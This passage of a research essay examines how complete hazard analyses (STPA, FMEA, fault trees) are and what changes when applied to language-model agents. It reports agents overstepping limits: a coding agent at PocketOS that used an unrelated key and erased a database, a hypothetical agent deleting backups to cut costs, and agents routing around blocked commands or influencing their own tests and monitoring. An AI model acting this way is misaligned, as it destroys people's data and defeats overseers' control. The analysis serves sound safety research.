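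4. Nobody sends a command, and the supplier erases the volume because of an unpaid bill.

In the first class, the analyst must explain why a controller with correct information would give the command. For the brake controller, engineers can look in its program. Thomas's list of possible answers includes the controller's responsibilities, which he says may be fixed in the design, given to the controller as it runs, or "adaptive", meaning the controller develops and changes them itself. "Adaptive" seems to fit a language-model agent, but it is a heading, and the analyst must fill in the entry under it. For the PocketOS agent, the entry would have been a login problem.

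### Broad and specific entries

A defender of STPA could reply that the analyst has gone into too much detail. STPA starts from a few losses that people choose and can therefore check against what they care about. Nobody has to guess how each part might fail. Thomas also tells analysts to start with a few broad scenarios, look for solutions, and refine only the scenarios they can't yet solve. If the company keeps two copies that the agent can't affect, it has enforced the constraint without needing to know which command the agent might have used.

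This is a good reply, and it shows why a short list of losses is worth having, but even a short list can have a gap. The analysis above lists only one loss, the destruction of data. If two other copies exist, moving a third to a laptop counts as safe, although anyone who steals the laptop can read every customer's file. A careful team would probably add the leak of customer data as a second loss.

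The lists after the first step are longer, and somebody still has to write them. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA to a coding agent, write that the process "enumerates unsafe control actions". *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of STPA with ChatGPT, notes that this step depends heavily on the analyst's expertise.

In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded STPA project on a high-consequence information system. A talented team of engineers had worked on it for several years, but it scored zero on 57 of 70 items based on the industry standard for STPA. The team had used STPA's terms without carrying out most of the required activities. In fairness to the team, the standard came out only in March 2025. Thomas and Young blame the lack of training, of an experienced facilitator and of a plan. Both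 helped to develop STPA or a version of it, which gives them some reason to fault the execution rather than the method. Whichever was at fault, a team can produce documents in the right format that leave out most of what matters.

The defender's advice to stay broad also has a drawback. An entry broad enough to cover every case gives the engineer little help with the design, and making it more specific leaves cases out.

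| Entry | Routes it covers | What an engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does something that leaves fewer than two copies of the data | All of them | Protect the copies, without knowing from what |
| The agent runs a command that erases customer data when fewer than two checked copies exist elsewhere | Any erasure from the command line, but no email or web form | Inspect commands before they run, if a program can tell which ones erase data |
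| The agent deletes a storage volume with the label "backup" | One | Block that command for those volumes |

Engineers can sometimes split a broad hazard into narrower ones while leaving almost nothing out. Leveson and Thomas split "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into ten narrower hazards, grouped under slowing down, speeding up and steering. An aircraft moving along the ground can do little else, so the three groups cover nearly everything. Designers can then assign each group to particular equipment, such as the brakes or the engines.

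The analyst of the cloud-bill agent could try the same thing with the data. A copy is lost if something erases it, overwrites it, destroys the disk or makes the copy unreadable, for example by losing the key to an encrypted file. This list is short and may well be complete, because it covers what can happen to stored data and leaves out how the agent causes it. But while the aircraft's designers know which equipment slows, speeds up and steers it, an engineer can't tell from this list which of the agent's commands, emails and web forms could lead to a copy being erased.

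## How complete are hazard lists for ordinary engineered systems?

The gaps in the cloud-bill agent's hazard list would matter less if analysts missed just as much in ordinary machines. Analysts do miss many hazards in ordinary machines, but how many is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list to compare an analysis with. Researchers have instead compared analysts' lists with one another or checked them against incidents.

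### Twenty-one students and three machines

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in a study with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Most were master's students who knew something about software in machines but little about safety analysis.

The students worked in three groups of seven on a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft system that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. Each group used a different method on each system, so that each method was used once on every system. For each task, a group had two hours of training and then up to two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements, which state what the software must or must not do to prevent hazards.

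| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% | All three pairs |
| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% | Tested together with the row above |
| Time taken, in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 | STPA slower than both others |
| Applicability, rated by students from 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | STPA above FMEA |
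| Understandability, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Ease of use, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |

(The ratings are medians and the other figures are means. The paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability, but its results show one between STPA and FMEA, with a p-value of 0.003.)

The groups found the most requirements with STPA. They spent 23% longer on it than on FMEA but found a 36% larger share of the requirements, so the extra time probably doesn't explain all of its lead. With fault trees, they produced the shortest lists but stopped half an hour early on average, so they didn't miss requirements for lack of time.

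The percentages in the first row add up to 100, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the three lists together without removing duplicates. If so, three groups with identical and perfect lists would each have scored 33%, so the students who scored 44% with STPA did not necessarily find 44% of what there was to find. The second row is a better guide to completeness because several groups could get credit for the same type of requirement, such as one about missing feedback. Even with STPA, the groups missed an average of 30% of the types that anyone found.

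The experiment produced only three lists per method, all by beginners, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

### Two analysts and one collision-avoidance system

More experienced analysts also disagree. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues studied a system that watches the road ahead of a car with radar and a camera, warns the driver of an obstacle, and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman analysed it with STPA. Beer, a consultant with long experience of software testing, then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

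Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA and Beer found 21 with FMEA, but their lists differed substantially. The paper counts 30 distinct hazards, with 13 found by both methods, nine only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. However, its item-by-item comparison shows 11 STPA hazards with no match in the FMEA. The figures differ because two of Sulaman's broader hazards each correspond to two of Beer's. Counting each of the 30 hazards once gives 11 found by both methods, 11 only by STPA and eight only by FMEA.

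Only Beer listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, an operating system that runs too slowly, and an attacker who poses as a sensor. Only Sulaman listed three kinds of false signal that would make the car brake for no reason. Sulaman rated seven of his 11 unmatched hazards as catastrophic, and Beer gave five of his eight the highest severity rating.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers matched the lists. They treated Beer's "display of warning fails" as a match for a warning that stops too soon, but counted a warning that never appears as found only by STPA. They also counted faulty radar and cameras as found only by FMEA, and incorrect input from the object detector as found only by STPA, though these look like much the same problem.

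The two lists allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Sulaman found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards on Beer's list, or 58%. If his 22 hazards were also 58% of all the hazards there were, the total was 22 ÷ 0.58 = 38, of which eight are on neither list. This assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. A hazard that one analyst overlooks is probably harder for the other to spot too, which would make the true total higher. Counting more hazards on the two lists as matches would lower the estimate.

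Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. But only one analyst applied each method, so the differences may have come from the two analysts rather than the methods.

### Two teams at one clinic

Hospital researchers have done more to separate the method's effect from the team's. They study how staff care for patients, which varies more than a machine's behaviour, but the analysts' task is similar.

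In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) recruited two teams from a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The teams worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other used a quicker method, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each task, and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The lists also had little overlap with the risks that staff had already identified in interviews, board meetings and investigations of past incidents.

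Matching the risks was difficult here too, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first about which ones were the same. For example, one team had written that staff might not know about a patient's transport needs, while the other had written that staff might not know about special requirements in general. The researchers eventually added a category for partial matches.

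Teams list different risks even when they use the same method. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups drew similar maps of the process, but few risks appeared on both lists.

### Checking the lists against incidents

Two teams can overlook the same hazard, so comparing their lists can make both look more complete than they are. Incident records can reveal some of these shared omissions.

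Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two of these analyses against recorded incidents. Teams at English teaching hospitals had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' database contained 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, and the teams had listed the types of 13 of them (59%). Neither team had thought of missed doses, the most common type of incident in the database, which accounted for seven of the other nine. The remaining two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

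The figure is similar in radiotherapy. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung treatment at a British centre, reports that the centre's FMEA did not anticipate 13 of 38 incidents (34%).

These percentages describe reported incidents, and staff don't report everything. Rare accidents may not appear in a few years of records. In Shebl and colleagues' study, the staff who reported the incidents rated the harm as minor or none.

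The best evidence on severe accidents comes from investigators. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, Kaszniak's employer, to show how analysts at chemical plants had missed or underestimated hazards. US regulations have required hazard analyses for some highly hazardous processes since the early 1990s, but Kaszniak blames these failures on continued misapplication of the methods. Because the board starts from accidents, its cases can't show how often an analysis misses something.

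Some omissions in hazard analyses are common enough for engineers to list them. In 2025, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published ten frequent shortcomings of these analyses. For example, analysts may note that a vessel could burst from overpressure without analyzing it further, or may forget to ask where a relief valve will discharge.

### Regulators take a second look at approved aircraft systems

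The FAA-sponsored evaluation of STPA also used real events for comparison. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, about 20 specialists took part from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, and ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. After some training, they applied STPA to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. A separate team collected in-service events from these systems that the analysts had not known about, and the participants then compared the events with the STPA analyses and the standard assessments.

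One system shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust on the ground, where it could push the aircraft off the runway. In the air, the same command could leave the aircraft with too little thrust to keep flying. vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, a set of slides on the project, describe three flaws that STPA revealed in systems then in service:

- Two failures could combine in a counter-intuitive way and lead the software to shut down both engines during take-off, flight or landing.
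- A single failure could affect several software systems and lead them to shut down both engines in flight.
- With no failure at all, three systems could interact so that both engines shut down if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

Both engines of an aircraft shut down in this way in 2016, causing only a delay. It happened again in 2018, and that aircraft was stuck on the runway after landing because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no broken part. Investigators eventually traced the shutdown to design flaws that, according to vanHoudt and Thomas, exactly matched the STPA results.

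Someone could have found the problem earlier. Thomas and Van Houdt summarise a 2014 project at Rolls-Royce in which engineers applied STPA to an equivalent engine control system. The system had already passed the usual reviews and two years of flight tests, but the engineers found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour. The two shutdowns happened on other aircraft, with systems that served the same purpose and that the FAA had approved without STPA.

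The participants also answered a survey, and the percentages fit about 16 respondents. All of them thought STPA would produce important safety insights beyond those of current processes, and 94% thought it addressed important gaps. When asked whether STPA should become part of safety assessment, 87% said yes and the rest didn't answer. Fewer, 69%, thought STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, while 6% said no and 25% didn't answer. Some had missed part of the discussion of those accidents.

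The survey is weak evidence because it records opinions after a training project. Thomas also helped to develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The engine shutdowns are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the method. They show that the standard analyses had dangerous gaps, but not how complete the STPA analyses were, since the report gives no count of the in-service events that STPA missed.

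The report also summarises a 2020 comparison by Thomas, in which separate teams of professionals used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to analyse the same cooling system. Design flaws in the system had led to real incidents that the teams did not know about, and only the STPA analysis found those flaws. This test has the same limitation, since a method can find the flaws behind known incidents and still miss others.

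Engineers at Boeing used STPA on an automated flight-test system, partly because the chief pilot wanted proof that they had "thought of all the ways this thing can go wrong". Although the system had already flown similar tests, the engineers found many new scenarios and changed the software and procedures. This made the system safer, but they couldn't prove that they had thought of everything.

### How the gaps get closed

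Every method leaves gaps, so it matters a great deal whether people can find them later. With an ordinary machine they often can, because the design stays the same. Nobody took preventive measures after the 2016 engine shutdown, so the same flaw caused the same kind of event in 2018. This time the investigation led to a safety bulletin, new procedures, new requirements and a software change. Once engineers have fixed a flaw like this, they can install the fix on every aircraft with the same system.

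The hospital teams could have found their largest gap without waiting for another incident, because the missed doses were already in the database. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a test of a reporting system linked to the FMEA database, so that analysts can use incidents to revise the list. A second team also helps, since more than half of what each team found at the warfarin clinic was missing from the other's list.

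None of these studies measured how quickly people find the hazards missing from a list, and a rare hazard may go unnoticed for decades. But once someone finds it, the discovery stays useful until the machine or its use changes, as the catalyst did at Moerdijk. The ten shortcomings AIChE lists include missing records of changes to a plant. Without those records, analysts can't tell which parts of an old hazard list still apply.

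## What changes when the system selects its own means?

Correcting a software flaw that shut down an aircraft's engines does not make the other possible causes of a shutdown more likely. Hazard analysts rely on this, because it means each fix removes that hazard's share of the total risk, even if the list of hazards is incomplete. But when a system selects its own means, blocking one way to its goal can lead it to take another, possibly one that nobody listed.

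### Chance, hostility and indifference

Disks fail by chance. Heat and age make failure more likely, but a broken backup does not. Design flaws are less random, since they cause the same trouble whenever the same conditions recur, but they don't depend on the state of protections elsewhere either.

An attacker who sets out to destroy a company's data will target the backups as well as the primary storage, because the data survive as long as either does. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities of failure, as in a fault tree, is then wrongly treating the failures as independent, since the attacker intends to cause both.

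Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, call these two cases probabilistic and strategic uncertainty. The office agent that has to cut the cloud bill fits neither. It is an optimiser, a system that looks for the option that does best on some measure, here the monthly bill. It selects its actions, as an attacker does, but not for the harm they cause. It deletes the backups because they cost money, and would leave them alone if they were free. Unless its training or instructions give weight to the data, losing the data doesn't affect its choice.

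(An agent can also cause harm in the other two ways. It may mistype a command, which is much like a random failure, or an outsider may trick it into carrying out an attack.)

### The data-loss tree with an agent in it

In the fault tree for the company's data, the yearly probability of permanent loss was about 0.0015. Most of this came from the primary storage failing (0.02) while the backup was unusable (0.05).

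Suppose the agent deletes the backups and nobody replaces them. The probability that the backup is unusable rises from 0.05 to 1, so the probability of losing both copies rises to 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Mistaken deletion still adds 0.0005, for a total of 0.0205 a year, or about one loss every 49 years instead of one every 670. The risk increases even though no part has failed. The true figure is probably higher, because a single mistaken command can now destroy the only copy.

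The analyst can fit this deletion into the existing tree under "backup is unusable", but the 0.05 probability for that event doesn't account for it. That estimate came from how often backup jobs break and how long staff take to notice, and neither depends on what the backups cost. A better estimate would include the probability that the agent decides to delete the backups, which depends on storage prices, the wording of the manager's request and what other expenses the agent could cut. If the analyst guesses one in ten, the backup is unusable with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the total more than doubles to 0.0034. But no equipment records support the guess, and a change in the supplier's prices could make it wrong.

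The tree has no branch for the agent's email asking the supplier to close an account, so the calculation would leave it out, as it would the expired payment card. If both copies are in that account, a 1% chance each year that the supplier closes it would add about 0.01, nearly seven times the original total.

### Closing one route of several

An analyst who learns of the email can add a branch for it, and engineers can block it. How much this helps depends on what the agent does next.

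If three independent routes to a loss each happen by chance in 1% of years, the probability that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If engineers close one route, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so closing a third of the routes removes about a third of the risk.

An agent might try three routes in turn until one works. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent fails only when all three fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Closing one route lowers that to 99%.

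| Routes still open | Loss by chance, 1% per route | Success by search, 90% per route |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| Two | 1.99% | 99% |
| One | 1% | 90% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Closing all the listed routes eliminates the risk only if the list is complete. If one route is missing from the list, the searching agent still succeeds 90% of the time.

Both columns come from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of open routes and p is the probability that each one works. A clumsier agent, whose routes each work 30% of the time, falls in between. Closing one of its three routes lowers its chance of success from 66% to 51%, a worthwhile improvement. Substitution is therefore a more serious problem with more capable agents.

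The two cases also differ in how much the unlisted route adds to the risk. If it happens by chance, it contributes 1% both before the engineers start and after they finish. If the agent would instead try it last, the agent reaches it only when the other three have failed, and succeeds by it in 0.1³ × 0.9 of cases, or 0.09%. Once the engineers close the three listed routes, this rises to 90%, a thousandfold increase. The physicists who reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. By that standard, the fourth route is negligible at the start, but it accounts for all of the risk by the end. Incident records would give little warning, because an agent that usually succeeds by its first route rarely uses the others.

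The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, which may be too pessimistic because one barrier can block many routes at once. For example, an agent with no login for the storage account can't use any of the commands that would erase the backups.

### When is an agent looking for a route?

The right-hand column applies only to an agent that is looking for a route to the loss. The cost-cutting agent's goal is to save money. Suppose it has ten equally good ways to do so, three of them dangerous to the data, and picks one at random. It then has a 30% chance of picking a dangerous one. If engineers block one of the three, the chance falls to two in nine, or 22%, and if they block all three it falls to zero. Now suppose one of the other seven is also dangerous, but nobody knows it. Blocking the three known dangers raises the chance that the agent picks this one from 10% to 14%, a far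 smaller rise than the one from 0.09% to 90%. A hazard list therefore works almost as well in this case as it does for a machine.

Listing hazards in advance works much less well if the dangerous options are also the ones that save the most. Deleting backups may be one such option, because they hold so much data that they are expensive to store. An agent that ranks its options by savings would then start with the dangerous option that saves the most and, if engineers blocked it, go on to the next. It would reach the harmless options only after the engineers had blocked every dangerous one that saved more, including any they hadn't thought of. A demanding target has a similar effect. If the manager wants the bill halved and all the harmless savings together come to 20%, every plan that meets the target includes something dangerous.

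A safeguard can also prompt an agent to look for another route, because the agent may treat a refused command as one more problem to solve. The coding agent at PocketOS, for example, used a key from an unrelated file after it ran into a login problem. If an agent stopped and asked its user at that point, blocking a route would work. The strength of the whole argument therefore depends on how often agents stop, which has to be determined by experiment.

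### The same dispute about terrorism

Risk analysts have already argued about much of this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, the national laboratories proposed that it use probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that Norman Rasmussen's team had applied to reactors. In its simplest form, analysts multiply three estimates:

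risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it does

Rasmussen himself warned in 1976 that the reactor study had assumed failures are basically random, and that this assumption is "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes the warning.

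*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors, and that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of assigning probabilities to their actions. Golany and colleagues compared how a defender with a limited budget should prepare for chance events and for a strategic adversary. They found that the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is strategic. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money in proportion.

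Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that every probability depends on what the person assessing it knows, whether the risk is terrorism, an earthquake or a machine, and that experts can reassess when the defences change. They also pointed out that the alternative to numbers is often vague words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked the others what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. But Ezell and colleagues conceded that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans.

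Brown and Cox replied with a worked example. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker always chooses the plan more likely to succeed, so a conventional analyst predicts plan B and protects its target.

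But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. The attacker uses plan B in the 60% of cases where it would work, and otherwise switches to plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only B's target now saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both targets lightly saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

The attacker might also be able to research both plans, or neither. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for these cases, which let us calculate the expected deaths under each defence.

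| What the attacker can find out first | Protect B's target heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. Concentrating on the predicted attack is twice as good as protecting both if the prediction holds, but more than twice as bad if the attacker can research both plans. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know which row applies choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which here is to protect both.

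They also show that past attacks can mislead defenders about which type of attack to defend against. In another invented example, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, yet B is about twice as easy for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeed in 50% of attempts at A and 91% at B, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. A has the higher overall rate because elite attackers made most of the attempts at A, while ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. A defender who strengthens defences against A will push attackers towards B. Records of agents' failures could mislead in the same way, because they show which routes earlier agents tried, not which routes are open.

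Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critical letter from Ezell and colleagues, added that analysts can't allow for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. This bears directly on the central point of Ezell and colleagues' defence, because experts can reassess a probability when they learn something, but not when only the attacker has learned it.

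A hazard analyst works from documents and interviews before the agent starts, while the agent reads the company's files as they are when it runs. To list the hazard, an analyst at PocketOS would have needed to know about the stray key, and anyone who knew about it would presumably have moved it. This argument doesn't depend on malice.

The National Research Council's committee largely sided with the critics. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as headings for organising information, but judged that multiplying them was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because a choice that changes one factor changes the others. Multiplication works for natural hazards. The committee found the department's models of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, where analysts also multiply the three factors, close to the state of the art. For terrorism, it recommended that the department consider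 alternatives to fixed probabilities, including game theory and attacker-defender models.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, had set out such models. They warn that a system can look safe in a fault tree, with no single point of failure and only improbable cut sets, and still not survive an intelligent attack. Their basic model has the form

max over x ( min over y ( c · y ) )

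Here x is the attack plan, a list with a 1 for each asset the attacker disables and a 0 for each one left alone. The attacker's resources limit the plan, for example to what three squads can do if each can destroy one section of pipeline. After the attack, the operators choose y, their plan for running the remaining assets, to minimize the cost c · y. The attacker chooses the x that makes this minimum cost as high as possible.

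The analyst doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack, because the model assumes that the attacker understands the system perfectly and chooses the most damaging plan available. An attacker who knows less can do no more damage. The analyst can also account for substitution by hardening an asset in the model and running it again to see what the attacker would target instead. Brown and colleagues illustrate their models with the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona, and an electrical transmission system.

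The analyst still needs a list of targets, since x has one entry for each asset, but doesn't have to know how the squad will destroy the pipeline. Companies can usually list their copies of important data more reliably than all the ways somebody might erase them. The analysis would still miss an attack on something that nobody recognised as an asset.

The model is too pessimistic for the cost-cutting agent, because it assumes the agent would destroy as much data as possible. An analyst could replace the attacker's aim with the agent's, which is to get the lowest bill, and then check which copies survive. That requires a list of the ways to save money, which nobody can complete, and some confidence about what the agent is really pursuing. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis.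 This method drops game theory's usual assumption that each side knows the other's aims and options. The analyst can therefore be unsure of the agent's aim and assign probabilities to several, but still has to list the agent's options for each one.

The National Research Council's committee called the modelling of new threats a large, unsolved question. It supported exercises in which experts play the attackers, and asked for a systematic way to get those experts' ideas into the models. It also warned that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning more than they help it.

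### Possibilities nobody has conceived of

Standard decision theory has the same gap. A decision-maker starts with all the possible states of the world and gives them probabilities that add up to one. A state that nobody has thought of gets no probability at all, rather than a low one. Decision theorists call not having thought of a state "unawareness".

*Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, a paper on protecting water systems, argues that if some acts can't be known before they happen, analysts can't assign probabilities even to the acts they do know. This is understandable, because the known acts have to share whatever probability the unknown ones leave over.

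The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a less drastic rule in 2013, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, when a new possibility appears, the old probabilities shrink in proportion to make room for it, so the ratios between them stay the same.

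In the original data-loss tree, if the company loses its data, the chance is about two in three that both copies failed and one in three that somebody deleted them by mistake. Suppose the analyst now learns that the agent might have an account closed, and judges that this would cause 40% of losses. The other two causes then fall to 40% and 20%, still in a ratio of two to one.

An analyst can use the rule to keep old judgments consistent after a discovery. The rule doesn't supply the 40%, and before the discovery it doesn't show that anything is missing. In later work, Karni and Vierø model a decision-maker who can suspect that there are possibilities they can't yet describe and give that suspicion some weight. This is closer to what an engineer does by adding a safety margin, though the engineer still has to decide its size.

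A searching agent can change even the fixed ratios. The agent in the earlier example tries routes in order, each of which works 90% of the time. It succeeds by the first route in 90% of cases and by the second in 9%, a ratio of ten to one. If the analyst discovers another route that the agent would try between these two, the figure for the old second route drops to 0.9% and the ratio becomes a hundred to one. The analyst has then learned something about the old routes as well, because the agent tries each one only when the ones before it have failed.

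### Burglars, operators and office workers

Engineers and managers might object that none of this is new, and that society can presumably live with inventive software if it already lives with inventive people. Burglars look for unlocked windows. Plant operators improvise, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling. Companies give thousands of employees a computer, a browser and an email account and tell them to save money, without asking a hazard analyst to list everything they might do.

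Much of this is right, but the way organisations manage inventive people supports the argument about lists. A bank has a vault that takes longer to open than the police take to arrive, which protects it even against burglary methods it has never heard of. Companies require two signatures for a large payment, whatever an employee's reason for making it. In both cases, the organisation limits what a person can reach or how much damage any one action can do, and uses lists for the rest.

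Other protections depend on facts about people that may not be true of agents. An employee told to cut the cloud bill usually knows that the company wants to keep its customers' data, and expects to be fired for destroying it. Fear of prison may deter a burglar. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters a great deal in security but plays no part in the analysis of equipment failures. An agent has no job to lose. It may well have learned from its training that backups matter, but the company needs it to act on that knowledge every time, even when deleting the backups would help it meet its target.

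Speed and the number of copies in use also matter. The deletion at PocketOS took seconds, so nobody had time to object. Ten employees given the same task will probably do it in different ways, but a thousand companies may use the same model. If one copy finds a harmful shortcut, the others are likely to find it too.

In some ways agents are easier to manage than people. An indifferent agent gains nothing from the loss, so an instruction to keep two copies of the data may be enough to change its plan, whereas nobody would expect that to work on a terrorist. A company can record every command an agent gives. It can also test the agent on the same task a thousand times with simulated data before letting it work on real data, and take away a tool without giving a reason, which no employer can do with a new member of staff.

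The comparison with people therefore weakens the broad claim that a system with open-ended means can't be made safe, but not the narrower claim that a hazard list isn't enough to make it safe. With employees, a list never had to be enough, because managers, auditors, security staff and the courts dealt with much of what the analysts left out. A company that installs an agent as it would any other software may have a hazard list without those other safeguards.

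## What happens when these methods are applied to language-model agents?

Several teams have tried to list the hazards of language-model agents, or of the models behind them, using STPA, methods that complement it, and a version of probabilistic risk assessment. All the teams warn that their lists may be incomplete.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

The most detailed attempt is the June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues, who analysed a fictional company that develops AI models and lets one of them write and run code for its own engineers. The team based the company on laws and on the public documents of real developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its safeguards include monitoring the agents, having people review the agents' code before it joins the shared codebase, and running at least some agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that limit what a program can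 reach. The team wanted to know whether people could still lose control, meaning that they could no longer check, undo or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees and FMEA but used neither. In their view, fault-tree analysts look for failed parts and assume that an identifiable event sets off the accident, whereas people might lose control of an agent gradually. FMEA teams study components one at a time, so they are less likely to notice dangers that arise between components. The criticism of fault trees is a little unfair. Unlike event trees, they don't need a triggering event, and they can include human mistakes, as the data-loss tree did. A more serious obstacle is the lack of probabilities to put in the tree. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, that no established framework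 breaks one down into steps, and that tests of how models are inclined to behave are too immature to supply probabilities.

The team began by choosing six losses to the company: its intellectual property, its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. The team treated society as a separate stakeholder with its own losses, such as deaths, and mostly left those out of the analysis.

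They then listed eight hazards, which in plain words are:

1. The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
2. The agent's work goes into use without effective independent checks.
3. People see important monitoring data only after automated programs have filtered them.
4. The safeguards don't match the model's real abilities or autonomy.
5. The agent works on a problem beyond those the company has validated it for.
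6. The agent acts faster than its overseers can notice and step in.
7. The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge its safety.
8. Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

This list is useful because it describes dangerous states without trying to predict how an agent would reach them. The deletion at PocketOS, for instance, fits two of the eight states. The agent could use a key that its task didn't require, and it erased the database in nine seconds, before anyone could step in.

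The list becomes harder to write in the later steps of STPA. The control structure has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. They have seven control actions between them, and the researchers found 22 unsafe versions of these. Sixteen belong to the two human controllers, who can do only a few things, such as stop the agent or change its permissions. The agent has two control actions, writing code and running shell commands, which are instructions typed at a command line.

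The results for the human controllers are specific enough to act on. One unsafe control action is that the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This might happen because the decision must go through a slow procedure or the warning sits in a queue. In the fictional company, people review flagged work about half an hour after the agent finishes it. A real company could measure its own delay and shorten it.

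The table has two entries for the agent's shell commands: not running a command the task needs, and running one that goes beyond the task. Like the "run a command" row for the cloud-bill agent, the second entry covers any number of commands and gives an engineer little help. The table has no entry for running a command at the wrong time, such as deleting old storage before checking the new copy. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would produce more unsafe control actions than theirs.

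The team had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios to explain how the 22 unsafe actions might come about, and then checked the scenarios. These were too detailed to manage, so a second copy of the model sorted them into more general types, 35 of which appear in the published table. In one, an agent that meets a restriction finds another way to do what it was doing. The table lists this as a single scenario, but it affects many of the others, because an agent that works around restrictions can undo the fixes for those other scenarios.

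The team warn that the language model's help may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and that readers should treat the results as "a set of candidates rather than a complete list". They also expect other analysts working from the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards, as the two teams at the warfarin clinic did.

### Gaps on paper and gradual drift

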